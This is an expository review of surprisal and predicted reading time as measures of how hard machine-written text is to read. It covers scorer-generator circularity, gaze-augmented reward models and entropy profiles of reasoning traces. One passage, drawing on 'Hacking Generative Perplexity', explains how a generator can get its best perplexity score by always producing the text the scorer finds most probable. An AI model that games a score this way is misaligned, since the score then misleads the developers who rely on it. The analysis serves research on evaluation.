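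Surprisal can also fit reading times well when the data contain a serious mistake. Oh and Schuler tested their 17 models on Natural Stories, a collection of self-paced reading data. In May 2025 its maintainers announced that the original release had misaligned the reading times by one word. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues note in *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) that more than 120 papers cite the collection and that surprisal had seemed to work well on it. They think this should make researchers ask what the fit had been measuring. Part of the answer may be spillover, in which a difficult word slows the reading of the words after it. Still, researchers who judged models by their fit had no reason to notice the error.

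### Statistics that readers don't share

A developer could choose a scorer without looking at any reading times, validate it on new readers, and still get misleading scores for machine-written text. Language models' predictions are much closer to one another's than to people's. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues took about 3,000 sentences with the last word missing and compared the probabilities that models gave to endings with how often people supplied those endings. The correlation between the probabilities from GPT-2 and a Pythia model of similar size was 0.92. Pythia matched people best, but its probabilities had a correlation of only 0.43 with people's answers. Some of the gap is noise, because a limited number of answers can't show how likely people are to give a rare ending.

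Besides facts and near-perfect recall of earlier text, Oh and Linzen list other advantages that models have over most readers. Models store fixed expressions from many dialects and professions, and can reproduce famous documents word for word. Their predictions are also more concentrated. A reader who doesn't know where Elvis Presley was born may find the name of any plausible city fairly predictable, while a model puts most of its probability on one. A scorer closely related to the generator may also assign low surprisal to the phrasings the generator uses most.

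Two quantities from information theory show how this affects a score. The entropy of a distribution, H, is the average surprisal the distribution assigns to text drawn from it, and it measures how varied that text is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(G || S), is the average number of extra bits of surprisal when S rather than G scores text written by G. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

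For a text x, the scorer's surprisal is −log₂ S(x). This equals −log₂ G(x) + log₂ [G(x) / S(x)], and averaging both parts over the texts that G writes gives

average surprisal for the scorer = H(G) + KL(G || S)

The same steps with the reader distribution in place of the scorer give

average surprisal for readers = H(G) + KL(G || p_H)

H(G) cancels when one subtracts the second line from the first, so the scorer's average error is

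error = KL(G || S) − KL(G || p_H)

A negative error means the scorer makes the text look easier than it is. If the generator scores its own text (S = G), the first term is zero and the score understates the surprisal for readers by KL(G || p_H), the largest understatement possible for a given generator and group of readers. The understatement grows as the generator's word choices differ more from what readers expect.

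Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, derive the scorer's half of this result for the perplexity of generated text under a fixed language model, a measure researchers use to compare text generators. They call this measure a double proxy because it uses a model in place of a person and probability in place of quality. The error formula covers only the first substitution. Even if we knew p_H exactly, the reader's surprisal might still be a poor measure of effort, as it seems to be in garden-path sentences.

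The cancellation of H(G) also means that a low score for machine-written text doesn't prove bias, since a generator that writes with little variety may be more predictable for everyone. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) measures self-perplexity, where the same model writes and scores. Perplexity is often lowest for text written mostly by the model and generally higher for human-written text, with human text revised by the model in between. Without data from human readers, one can't tell how much of the difference people would notice.

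### An example with three endings

Suppose an answer about bread ends with "The yeast fills the dough with" followed by "gas", "bubbles" or "fizz". The generator, which also scores the answer, picks these words with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Human writers pick them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and readers expect them with those same probabilities. The table gives the average surprisal, in bits, of the last word.

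| Writer | Scorer | Readers | Scorer's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.92 | 1.40 | −0.48 |
| Human | 2.12 | 1.57 | +0.55 |
| Human minus machine | 1.20 | 0.17 | +1.03 |

The machine's text is slightly easier for readers, because it more often uses the word they find most likely. But the gap is 1.20 bits under the scorer and only 0.17 bits for readers. The scorer makes the machine's text look too easy and the human text look too hard, and the two errors add up. When the scorer is the generator, G, and readers' expectations match the distribution of human writing, p_H, the gap is exaggerated by KL(G || p_H) + KL(p_H || G). This sum can't be negative, so any exaggeration favours the machine.

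A generator can improve this score by becoming more repetitive. If it always ends with "gas", the scorer's average drops from 0.92 bits to 0.32, while the readers' average drops only from 1.40 to 1.32. Franca and Tong prove that, in general, a generator gets the lowest possible score by always producing the text to which the scorer assigns the highest probability. That generator scores better than a perfect copy of the scorer, which would score 0.92 here.

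With different readers, the score can get the order wrong as well as the size of the gap. Suppose the generator stays the same, but human writers and readers now prefer "bubbles", with probabilities of 0.2 for "gas", 0.5 for "bubbles" and 0.3 for "fizz". Machine text now averages 2.13 bits of surprisal for readers and human text 1.49, so people find the human text more predictable by 0.65 bits. The scorer still rates the machine text as more predictable, by 1.80 bits.

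### When the error does harm

An error in a score matters only if it changes what someone concludes or does. When a developer compares two texts, the difference between their scores is the difference in surprisal for readers plus the difference between the two errors, so if both texts have the same error, it cancels. There is no error if the scorer's probabilities match those of readers, even if the scorer and the generator are the same model.

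The score can favour the wrong text only if low surprisal counts as good and the candidates differ in how closely they match the scorer's habits. Comparing a chatbot related to the scorer with an unrelated one, or with human writers, clearly meets the second condition. Drafts from a single generator can meet it too, because the error varies from text to text. In the first version of the bread example, the scorer's surprisal is 1 bit too low for "gas" and about 1.6 bits too high for "bubbles", although the same generator can produce either word.

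This does no damage if the developer only wants the most predictable ending, because "gas" is also the best choice for readers. It becomes a problem when the developer has to weigh ease of reading against another goal. Suppose "bubbles" explains the process better, and the developer would accept 1 extra bit of surprisal for that. The scorer assigns "bubbles" 3 extra bits, so the developer rejects it, even though it would be only about 0.4 bits more surprising to readers. If the score is used as a training reward, the generator can learn the same preference.

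Human data can correct the error only if they cover the generator's own kind of text, because KL(G || S) and KL(G || p_H) are both averages over what the generator writes. Reading times for newspaper articles show how well a scorer works on newspaper articles, but it could work perfectly there and still misjudge a phrase that rarely appears in them. With reading times for both human and machine text, a developer could estimate how much the scorer understates the difficulty of the machine's text and adjust the scores by that amount. This would correct the comparison between writers on average, but not the differences among one generator's drafts.

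Training the scorer on reading times might also make it less similar to the generator. Kiegeland and colleagues found that as GPT-2 got better at predicting reading times, its perplexity on ordinary text generally rose, so it moved away from the corpus distribution that most language models approximate. Their data couldn't show whether this makes a scorer less biased toward machine-written text.

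The bias reverses if high surprisal counts as good, for example as a sign of originality. A scorer related to the generator then underrates the generator's text. In the first version of the bread example, it would rate the human endings as 1.20 bits more original, although readers would find them only 0.17 bits more surprising.

### Hard cases

Using a scorer with a different name or from a different company doesn't avoid circularity if that scorer learned from the generator's outputs, a procedure called distillation. Suppose a distilled scorer gives the three endings probabilities of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. The machine's text then scores 0.93 bits instead of 0.92, so nearly the whole understatement remains. The bias depends on how closely the two models' probabilities agree on the generator's text, and their names, sizes and owners are only rough clues to that. A small model from the generator's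 own family might even be less biased than a large distilled one, if the small model had failed to learn the generator's probabilities.

An older model trained on human text, such as GPT-2, is a better choice in this respect. It was not trained on modern chatbot prose, so it might assign higher surprisal to recent names or stock chatbot phrases than readers would. But like modern generators, it learned from web text, including many of the same facts and expressions that readers don't know. If its probabilities for the three endings were 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the gap between human and machine text would be 0.40 bits. That is still more than twice the gap for readers, though much closer to it than 1.20 bits. Overestimates and underestimates of surprisal can also cancel on average, so that the score looks accurate overall but is still too low for phrases that both models learned and too high for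 newer ones.

Older scorers also make large errors that have nothing to do with the generator. Franca and Tong wrote a program that repeatedly lists the 64 most common tokens in a collection of text, in order of frequency. Their scorer, GPT-2 large, gave this a perplexity of 29.4, against 56.9 for real text from the collection. Another program picked common tokens at random and then copied the whole sequence once, which scored 62. If the copy were perfectly predictable, the random half alone would have a perplexity of about 3,800, so the low score probably comes from the model's ability to predict repeated text. No language model wrote these texts, and GPT-2 is no better than readers at identifying common words. The scores are badly wrong without being circular, and switching to another unrelated scorer that predicts repetition equally well wouldn't fix them.

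When the scorer doesn't see the prompt that the generator answered, it assigns lower probability to the topic words. This raises KL(G || S) and can make machine text look harder than it is for the reader, who usually knows the question. If the scorer is the generator itself, and its probabilities without a prompt are an average over all the prompts it might have received, the extra surprisal equals, on average, the number of bits of information that an answer gives about its question. The increase is therefore largest for specific answers and smallest for generic openings. The scorer also still assigns high probability to the generator's habitual phrasing, so hiding the prompt adds a new error without removing the old one.

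Showing the scorer the prompt has its own problems. In the 2024 experiment by Gruteke Klein and colleagues, half of the participants saw a question before they read the paragraph that answered it. Giving the model the same question didn't make its surprisal a better predictor of their reading times. When people reread an article and the model had the first copy in its context, surprisal fell almost to zero and no longer predicted reading times at all. Similarly, if a user pasted in a long report and asked for spelling corrections, a scorer given the prompt would assign low surprisal to nearly every word of the answer, but a colleague who received the corrected report would be reading it for the first time. Chatbots may also have hidden instructions from their developer, and a scorer given those has information that no reader has.

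Someone who reads chatbot answers every day may come to expect their phrasing, which brings p_H closer to G. Statistics that the scorer shares with the generator stop being a source of circularity once readers share them too. If readers of the bread answer moved halfway towards the generator, to probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the score would understate the surprisal of machine text by 0.13 bits instead of 0.48. The gap between human and machine text would grow from 0.17 bits to 0.63 for these readers, so more of the scorer's 1.20-bit gap would be real.

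There is some evidence that experience changes expectations in this way. Oh and Linzen cite a study by Škrjanec and Demberg in which training language models on some text from fields such as biology and physics made them better at predicting how experts in those fields read. Too much of this training made the predictions worse, presumably because the models had learned more than the experts. If the same is true of chatbot prose, regular users would get better at predicting its common phrases, but never as good as a related model. The same scorer could then be nearly unbiased for regular users but biased in the machine's favor for people who rarely read such text.

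## Surprisal and predicted reading time as scores for machine-written text

*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (Cekini, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) compares 496 human-written news articles with a language model's rewrites of them, using two estimates of reading effort. The rewrites were easier to read than the originals as measured by surprisal, but harder as measured by predicted reading time per word. Other researchers have used similar scores to steer a generator towards easier text and to pick out good reasoning. How far circularity could distort each result depends on what the scorer was trained on, how closely it is related to the generator, and whether people read the text.

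### Rewritten news articles

Cekini and colleagues took ten articles by each of 50 Reuters authors. They asked GPT-5.6 Terra, which OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes as a balanced model for everyday work, to rewrite each article in its own words without adding or omitting anything of substance. The model refused four of the 500 requests, citing sensitive content.

The main scorer, RoBERTa-RT, is an eye-tracking predictor built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. RoBERTa represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text, and a small added network predicts total reading time from this list. Cekini and colleagues trained both parts on people's average reading times for newspaper articles, an Agatha Christie novel and short encyclopedic texts, all written by humans. They computed surprisal separately with OPT-125M, a small language model from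 Meta trained only on text.

| Average | Human articles | Rewrites | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per article | 511 | 496 | −2.7% |
| Letters per word | 4.95 | 5.25 | +6.1% |
| Surprisal per token | 2.95 | 2.76 | −6.5% |
| Predicted time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms | +1.6% |
| Predicted time per article | 117.1 s | 115.6 s | −1.2% |

The predicted time per article is slightly lower for the rewrites because they are shorter. For someone who wants the whole story, this total matters more than the time per word. But Cekini and colleagues used the rewrites as the model returned them, so part of the saving could come from details the model dropped.

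Word length could explain why the two estimates conflict. Like "converts" in the earlier answer about yeast, the words in the rewrites tend to be longer and rarer but easier to predict in context. The average word is 0.3 letters longer in the rewrites. At the 12.7 milliseconds per letter that Berzak and colleagues report, this should add 3.8 milliseconds per word, about the size of the gap that RoBERTa-RT predicts. The two estimates also tended to move together across pairs, with larger drops in surprisal accompanying smaller increases in predicted time per word.

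Cekini and colleagues averaged surprisal over tokens. This may explain some of the drop, because the longer, rarer words in the rewrites probably take more tokens each. If the rewrites had 7% more tokens per word, their surprisal per word would match the originals'.

### Can the predictor detect a gap of 3.5 milliseconds?

Cekini and colleagues tested RoBERTa-RT on texts with real reading times. Its estimate of a text's average time per word was off by 15.0 milliseconds on unseen articles from the main training collection and by 16.1 on Provo, a separate collection. The 3.5-millisecond gap between human and machine text is less than a quarter of either error. Cekini and colleagues acknowledge that these tests don't establish how accurate the predictor is for small differences between individual texts, but argue that it can still reveal systematic patterns across many pairs.

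This defence works for random errors. If the errors were independent from text to text, averaging over 496 pairs would shrink them to a little over 1 millisecond. The two versions of an article also cover the same subject, so some errors should cancel within each pair.

Averaging can't remove an error that affects all machine-written text in the same way. If RoBERTa-RT overestimated reading times for the rewrites by just 1.5% more than for the originals, that would account for the entire gap. The tests can't rule this out, because people wrote all the test passages. The news articles also differ from those passages. RoBERTa-RT predicts about 230 milliseconds per word for the articles, while readers averaged 193 and 200 in the two test collections.

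It is also unclear how much the language model inside RoBERTa-RT contributes on unfamiliar text. Cekini and colleagues compared RoBERTa-RT with simpler predictors that used 15 features, including word length, word frequency and GPT-2 surprisal. RoBERTa-RT beat the best of these by 3.7 milliseconds on unseen articles from the main collection, but by only 0.4 milliseconds on Provo.

Nobody has measured how people read these 496 pairs. Cekini and colleagues say studies with human participants are needed to establish whether the predicted differences are real.

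### Why a small scorer finds machine text predictable

OPT-125M isn't neutral between human and machine text just because it is a different model from GPT-5.6 Terra. *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2023) tested how well 23 models could recognise text from 15 generators. OPT-125M was the best all-round detector among the fully trained models. The average likelihood it assigned was consistently higher for machine text than for human text, even when the generator was much larger or came from another developer.

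The detection method compares the probability of a text with the probabilities of slightly altered copies. Changing a few words tends to lower the probability of machine text more than that of human text, because the generator's original words were already likely ones. Given one text from ChatGPT and one from a person, the method would rank them correctly 81% of the time using OPT-125M, but only 58% using OPT-6.7B, a larger model from the same family. Guessing would give 50%. The larger model also assigned most generators' text about the same likelihood as human text, or a lower one.

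The 6.5% drop in surprisal might therefore have been smaller, or absent, if Cekini and colleagues had used a larger scorer. Human readers may also find the rewrites more predictable, but testing that requires data on how people read them, because the scorer is biased towards text from so many generators.

Official letters can be hard to read even when their surprisal is low. *Glitter* (Černý, Kvapilíková and Cinková, 2026) describes a tool that colours each word of an administrative text by its GPT-2 surprisal, to help writers find difficult passages. The tool marked formulaic phrases such as "submit all required documentation within the prescribed time limits" as highly predictable, although a writer could put them more plainly. Černý and colleagues attribute this to the legal and bureaucratic documents in GPT-2's training text, which most recipients of such letters have never read. They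 suggest treating long runs of very predictable words as a possible sign of difficulty.

So far the tool has been checked only by inspecting a limited number of texts, not by testing readers. If a chatbot used the same formulas in a letter and GPT-2 scored it, the result would be circular, because both models would have learned formulas that the recipient might not know.

### Steering a generator with predicted reading time

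An eye-tracking predictor can also influence text while a model is writing it. Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, add a predicted reading time to the generator's own preferences at every step:

total score = log P(text so far) + weight × predicted reading time

The reading time is the sum of the predicted first-pass times of all the words so far, each measured in standard deviations from the average. A negative weight favours words with short predicted reading times, a positive weight favours words with long ones, and a weight of zero removes the predictor's effect.

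In the earlier choice between "converts" and "turns", the probabilities were 1/8 and 1/64, and their natural logarithms are −2.08 and −4.16. Suppose the predicted reading time is 0.8 standard deviations above average for "converts" and 0.3 below average for "turns". With a weight of −2 on reading time, "converts" scores −2.08 − 1.6 = −3.68 and "turns" scores −4.16 + 0.6 = −3.56, so "turns" scores higher. With a weight of −1, "converts" would still score higher. At a weight of −2, a word whose predicted reading time is one standard deviation shorter can outscore a word that is up to 7.4 times as likely.

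The system uses beam search, which keeps the eight best partial texts and extends them in parallel. This lets it drop a word whose predicted reading time rises once all its tokens are in place.

The generator was Llama 3.2, a Meta model with 3 billion parameters. The predictor was a small GPT-2 model that Säuberli and colleagues trained on the eye movements of 107 native English speakers reading machine-written text. Unlike RoBERTa-RT, it was therefore trained on the kind of text it would score, though not on text from Llama 3.2. It explained 35.5% of the variation in first-pass times on unseen texts, compared with 31.4% for a linear regression that used only the length and frequency of the current word and the two before it.

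Weights above 3 or below -3 tended to make the stories repetitive, because the reading-time term then outweighed the generator's own word probabilities. At a weight of 5, a story about a woman who always comes second turned into a chain of words joined by hyphens. The predictor presumably treated the chain as a single word with a very long reading time.

### The test on readers

Säuberli and colleagues generated six short stories at each of three weights (−2, 0 and 2). They then tracked the eyes of 12 native and 12 advanced non-native English speakers as each person read two stories at each weight. The table gives first-pass time per word at a weight of 0, followed by the changes that steering produced.

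| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 0 | 90.1 ms | 129.9 ms |
| Change at weight −2 | −11.4 ms | −13.4 ms |
| Change at weight 2 | +30.3 ms | +47.7 ms |
| Change at −2, allowing for word length and prevalence | −0.7 ms | +0.1 ms |
| Change at 2, allowing for word length and prevalence | −0.1 ms | +8.1 ms |

Steering changed reading times in the intended direction for both groups, and readers' ratings of difficulty rose with the weight. Steering was more effective at making stories harder than easier. Säuberli and colleagues point out that a text can always be made harder to read, but only so much easier.

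The last two rows show why it worked. Once the analysis allowed for word length and prevalence, the share of native speakers who know a word, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Only the 8.1-millisecond effect for non-native speakers remained distinguishable from zero, perhaps because the harder stories contained many words they didn't know. The predictor had mostly changed the length and familiarity of the words the generator chose. A simple rule favouring short, well-known words might have worked about as well, but the experiment didn't test one.

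The study has two other limits. Its statistical analysis allowed for differences between readers but not between stories, and there were only six stories at each weight, so the estimates are probably less certain than they look. The predictor estimates only first-pass time, so it could rate a garden-path sentence as easy even if readers have to go back to the beginning. Säuberli and colleagues tried to predict a measure that includes going back, but the predictor did much worse at it.

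Still, the study measured real people's reading times, so the result doesn't depend on trusting a language model's estimate of human effort. The same generator wrote all the stories. If the predictor had merely favoured phrasing typical of language models, the readers' eye movements would not have followed its predictions.

### Uniform information density in reasoning

Researchers have also used surprisal and related measures to judge reasoning traces, the text a model writes before it answers. The idea comes from the uniform information density hypothesis, which holds that speakers spread information as evenly as they can over what they say.

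Spreading surprisal evenly across words saves effort only if effort grows faster than surprisal does. Suppose the effort for a word is the square of its surprisal. Two words of 4 bits each take 16 + 16 = 32 units of effort, while words of 1 and 7 bits take 1 + 49 = 50, although each pair totals 8 bits. If effort is proportional to surprisal, both pairs take the same effort. Most of the reading data discussed earlier fit a straight line, so there is little reason to expect that evenness alone makes text easier to read.

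Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning Traces*, tested whether evenness is a sign of correct reasoning. They wrote a short paper and a longer one under this title, both dated October 2025, and have since revised the longer one. In both, they split each trace into steps at its blank lines. For every token in a step, they computed the entropy of the generating model's next-token probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over many possible tokens. They averaged this entropy over the step to get the step's information density.

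They then rescale each trace so that its lowest step is 0 and its highest is 1. A trace is globally even if the rescaled values have low variance. The longer paper adds a measure of local evenness, which counts unusually large jumps, by that trace's standards, between neighbouring steps. A trace whose entropy declines gradually from start to finish is globally uneven but locally even.

For each problem, Gwak and colleagues sampled five traces, chose one based on its evenness, and checked its answer. The table shows the share of correct answers on AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics contest.

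| Trace selected | Qwen3-8B, short paper | Qwen3-8B, longer paper | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, longer paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all traces | 67% | 67% | 40% |
| Globally uneven | 72% | 70% | 52% |
| Globally even | 64% | 66% | 33% |
| Locally even | not tested | 69% | 53% |
| Locally uneven | not tested | 63% | 27% |

The short paper's abstract links correct answers to traces that are uneven globally, while the longer paper's abstract links them to traces that are uniform locally. In the longer paper, Gwak and colleagues found that correct traces tend to start with high, fluctuating entropy and then settle towards zero as the model approaches an answer. Incorrect traces stay flatter overall but contain sudden spikes.

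The evidence for this pattern is much stronger for the DeepSeek model than for Qwen3-8B. With 30 problems, each is worth 3.3 percentage points, so no gain for Qwen3-8B exceeds one and a half problems. On another contest, choosing globally uneven traces lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 68% to 61%.

Gwak and colleagues suggest that reasoning differs from speech because it has no listener. To test this, they told the models to explain their reasoning to someone. Large jumps became less common, by 29% for Qwen3-8B and 18% for the DeepSeek model. But global variance rose by 6% and 11%, although under their hypothesis a listener should make information more even. Both changes brought the traces closer to the profile of correct ones, yet accuracy fell by 4 percentage points in each model. The profile may help choose among finished traces, but this experiment gives no reason to think producing it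 on purpose improves reasoning.

Kalhan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) report in *The Density of Thought* that the pattern depends on training. They say that correct traces are more even than wrong ones in models trained on example answers, but less even in models distilled from one that learned by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Their figures, from only 60 problems, don't support this contrast. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, correct traces had higher variance than wrong ones, and so were less even, under both kinds of training.

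A steering experiment in the same paper gives a stronger reason for caution. When Kalhan and colleagues inserted a corrective phrase each time a trace strayed from the intended density, accuracy fell from 60% to 8%. Interrupting a calculation partway through might cause such a drop whatever the phrase was meant to correct.

### Whose effort does a reasoning score measure?

In both papers by Gwak and colleagues, the model that wrote the trace also supplies the entropy used to score it. This isn't circular when the aim is to predict correct answers, because the answer key doesn't depend on the model. It would become circular if someone used the profile to judge how easily a person could follow the trace. Gwak and colleagues warn against this and describe their measures as diagnostics of the model's reasoning, not as proxies for human-likeness.

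They nevertheless suggest that human and machine reasoning share a structure. They cite *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) for the claim that traces people can interpret are also easier for models to learn from, but that study found nearly the opposite.

Bhambri and colleagues trained four models on different kinds of trace for the same questions. Raw traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 gave the best accuracy in three of the four models, while short traces that a program had assembled from the relevant facts were among the least useful for training. The researchers then showed each kind of trace to a separate group of 25 people. But participants rated their understanding of the R1 traces at 3.46 on a five-point scale, against 4.56 for the short traces, and found the R1 traces about twice as mentally demanding.

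The R1 traces were much longer, which may explain part of the difference. Bhambri and colleagues also didn't measure information density or reading time. But their results show that a trace can be useful to a model but hard for people to follow, so a score that identifies successful reasoning needs a separate test on readers before anyone uses it to judge clarity.

### Comparing the pipelines

The table covers the scores applied to machine-written text in these studies.

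| Score | What the scorer learned from | Generator | Did people read the text? | Exposure to circularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-RT reading time (Cekini and colleagues) | General text, then people's reading times for human-written text | GPT-5.6 Terra | No | Unknown, because nobody has checked it against reading times for machine text |
| OPT-125M surprisal (Cekini and colleagues) | General text only | GPT-5.6 Terra | No | High, because the scorer favours text from many generators |
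| Gaze-guided reading time (Säuberli and colleagues) | General text, then people's reading times for machine-written text | Llama 3.2 | Yes, 24 people | Low for first-pass time, untested for rereading |
| Entropy profile (Gwak and colleagues) | Same training as the generator, since they are one model | Qwen3 and DeepSeek models | No | Low for predicting correct answers, very high if used to judge ease of reading |

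## Predicted eye movements inside reward models

A developer can give predicted reading time to a reward model as an extra input, rather than use it as the final score, and let human preferences determine how it affects the score. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method as GazeReward and was published at a machine learning conference in 2025.

### How GazeReward works

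An ordinary reward model starts as a pretrained language model. Its developers replace the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, then train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where someone has marked which response is better. If the two responses score r₁ and r₂, the model's estimate of the probability that a person prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

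Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 give a probability of 73%, and equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the parameters to raise this probability for the responses that people chose.

GazeReward changes what goes into the model:

1. An eye-tracking predictor reads the prompt and response and estimates one or more reading measures for each token. Its own parameters stay fixed.
2. A small network called a projector turns each token's estimates into an embedding, a list of numbers in the format that the reward model uses to represent tokens.
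3. The system either places these gaze embeddings in front of the text embeddings, between two special markers, or adds them to the text embeddings number by number. Adding requires an extra step if the two models split words differently. The system then sums the estimates for each word and divides them among the reward model's tokens.
4. The reward model computes a score from the combined input and learns from the preference pairs as usual.

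Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tried two predictors of eye movements. One combines word embeddings from T5, a Google language model, with a small recurrent network, and estimates only total reading time. The other is built on RoBERTa and estimates up to five measures, including the number of fixations. Both were trained on eye-movement recordings of people reading ordinary text, from datasets with 12 to 84 readers each, so nobody has to read the responses with an eye tracker.

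In the answer about bread dough, a predictor would probably give "converts" a longer reading time than "turns". When Säuberli and colleagues used predicted reading time to steer a generator, they decided in advance whether long times counted for or against a word. GazeReward learns this from the preference labels. If people tend to choose detailed answers full of technical terms, a long predicted reading time can raise the score.

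### Accuracy with and without gaze

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used two preference datasets. OASST1 contains conversations in which volunteers wrote both the prompts and the assistant's replies, then ranked the replies. In HelpSteer2, people rated the helpfulness of responses written by language models and human annotators. Each dataset supplied about 6,000 training pairs. The table shows the share of unseen pairs in which the reward model scored the preferred response higher, averaged over three training runs.

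| Base model | OASST1, text only | OASST1, best gaze version | HelpSteer2, text only | HelpSteer2, best gaze version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 70.2% | 54.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 71.5% | 53.3% | 62.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 54.1% | 58.7% |

Choosing the best version after seeing the test results overstates the method's gains, but all 30 combinations of predictor, dataset and model beat their text-only baseline by at least 1.3 percentage points. The test sets are small, with 416 and 364 pairs, so the 6-point gain for Llama 3 8B on OASST1 is about 25 pairs. The text-only models were also weak. On HelpSteer2 they did little better than guessing, so there was a lot of room for any useful addition to improve them.

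### Spreading reading time over neighbouring words

Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, later reported a larger improvement. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, start from the fact that readers see more than the word they are looking at. In English, they take in useful information from about 4 letters to the left of the point of fixation and 15 to the right. Lee and colleagues therefore share out each token's predicted reading time among its neighbours, with weights that shrink with distance:

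weight = exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

The weights for each token are rescaled to sum to one, so the total reading time stays the same. During training, the reward model learns separate widths σ to the left and right. For Llama 3 8B on OASST1, with the gaze embeddings in front of the text, the learned widths averaged 0.80 tokens to the left and 3.47 to the right. With those values, about 19% of the reading time for a token in the middle of a long text stays on that token, while 72% moves to later tokens and 9% to earlier ones.

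The table shows accuracy over six training runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Data | Base model | Gaze embeddings | Without spreading | With spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | In front of text | 68.4% ± 3.9 | 74.7% ± 1.6 |
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B | In front of text | 69.2% ± 4.9 | 74.8% ± 1.3 |
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Added to text | 70.3% ± 1.3 | 71.9% ± 1.2 |
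| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B | Added to text | 69.3% ± 0.8 | 71.2% ± 1.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B | In front of text | 59.5% ± 3.7 | 62.6% ± 1.7 |
| UltraFeedback | Llama 3 8B | In front of text | 65.7% ± 2.1 | 74.2% ± 0.5 |

The unspread runs in the top row vary so much that a single run could easily score anywhere from the mid-60s to the low 70s. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues reported a standard deviation of only 0.4 points for a very similar setup, but from three runs. Even so, the 6.3-point gain in that row is more than three times its standard error. The 3.2-point gain on HelpSteer2 is only about twice its standard error, so that evidence is weaker.

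The gain seems to come more from letting the model tune the widths of the spread than from imitating human vision. On OASST1, a spread with equal widths on both sides reached 74.2%, almost as good as the learned lopsided one. A fixed spread four times as wide to the right as to the left reached only 71.5%, although its proportions were close to the average that the model learned. On HelpSteer2, the learned spread was wider to the left, the opposite of the human pattern. Lee and colleagues also suggest that spreading smooths out errors in the predictions for individual tokens, which would explain why the runs became more consistent.

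They compared reward models that used spread gaze only with ones that used unspread gaze, never with one that had no gaze features. Their results therefore show that spreading helps a model that already uses predicted gaze, but not how much the gaze itself contributes.

### Gaze in the training of generators

A better reward model is useful mainly if it leads to better generators. Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, tested this with two generators of 7 billion parameters. In one experiment they used GazeReward's scores as the training reward. In another they kept an ordinary reward model and used predicted total reading time to divide its score among the tokens of a response:

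token's reward = total reward × e^(token's reading time) / sum of e^(reading time) over all tokens

If three tokens have predicted times of 0, 1 and 2 units and the response earns a reward of 1, the tokens receive shares of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. When a response has a positive score, training reinforces the words with the longest predicted times most, so the method doesn't reward easy text.

Both methods sped up training. One generator reached its plateau after 41 steps without gaze, 28 with GazeReward and 22 with the divided reward. The other took 53, 29 and 31 steps. Final quality, measured by a reward model not used in training, was about the same.

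Dividing the reward may have helped for reasons unrelated to reading. Galliamov and colleagues cite earlier work in which dividing it according to a reward model's attention weights, with no human data, also made training faster. They didn't compare the two methods. Their predictor gave verbs and nouns about six times as much weight as determiners such as "the", so a simple rule favouring verbs and nouns might work as well.

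In *The Pupil Becomes the Master* (2024), Kiegeland and colleagues used eye movements recorded from real readers as feedback to train a language model to write text with a chosen sentiment. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025), in *AlEYEgnment*, applied DPO to 153 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that 38 people had read. They added a penalty for representing the two sentences of a pair similarly, and the penalty was larger for pairs where readers' eye movements differed more between the two sentences. Without gaze data, the trained model then judged whether new sentences were grammatical. On sentences unlike the training data, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 67% after ordinary DPO and 73% with no extra training.

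### Where the gain comes from

Predicted gaze is calculated from the same text that the reward model reads, so it can't add information about a response, unlike the gaze and mouse movements that Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded from users in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. At best, predicted gaze makes a helpful pattern easier to learn from a few thousand pairs.

That pattern might come from the readers whose eye movements trained the predictor. But much of predicted reading time reflects word length and frequency, which a developer could supply directly. The RoBERTa-based predictor's output also marks where words begin, because it gives a word's whole value to its first token and zero to the rest.

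The extra parameters alone are unlikely to explain the improvement, since the projector has about half a million and the reward model has 7 or 8 billion. Putting gaze embeddings in front of the text also roughly doubles the input length, which gives the model more computation. But this can't be the whole explanation either, because adding the gaze embeddings to the text embeddings leaves the length unchanged and still raised accuracy on OASST1 by 2.8 to 4.3 points.

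The gain could also come from the language model inside the predictor. This is plausible for RoBERTa, but the predictor passes only one to five numbers per token to the reward model. The T5-based predictor is about a seventh of the size and supplies a single number, yet it gave the best results on HelpSteer2 for both Llama models, so a large gain did not require a stronger language model inside the predictor.

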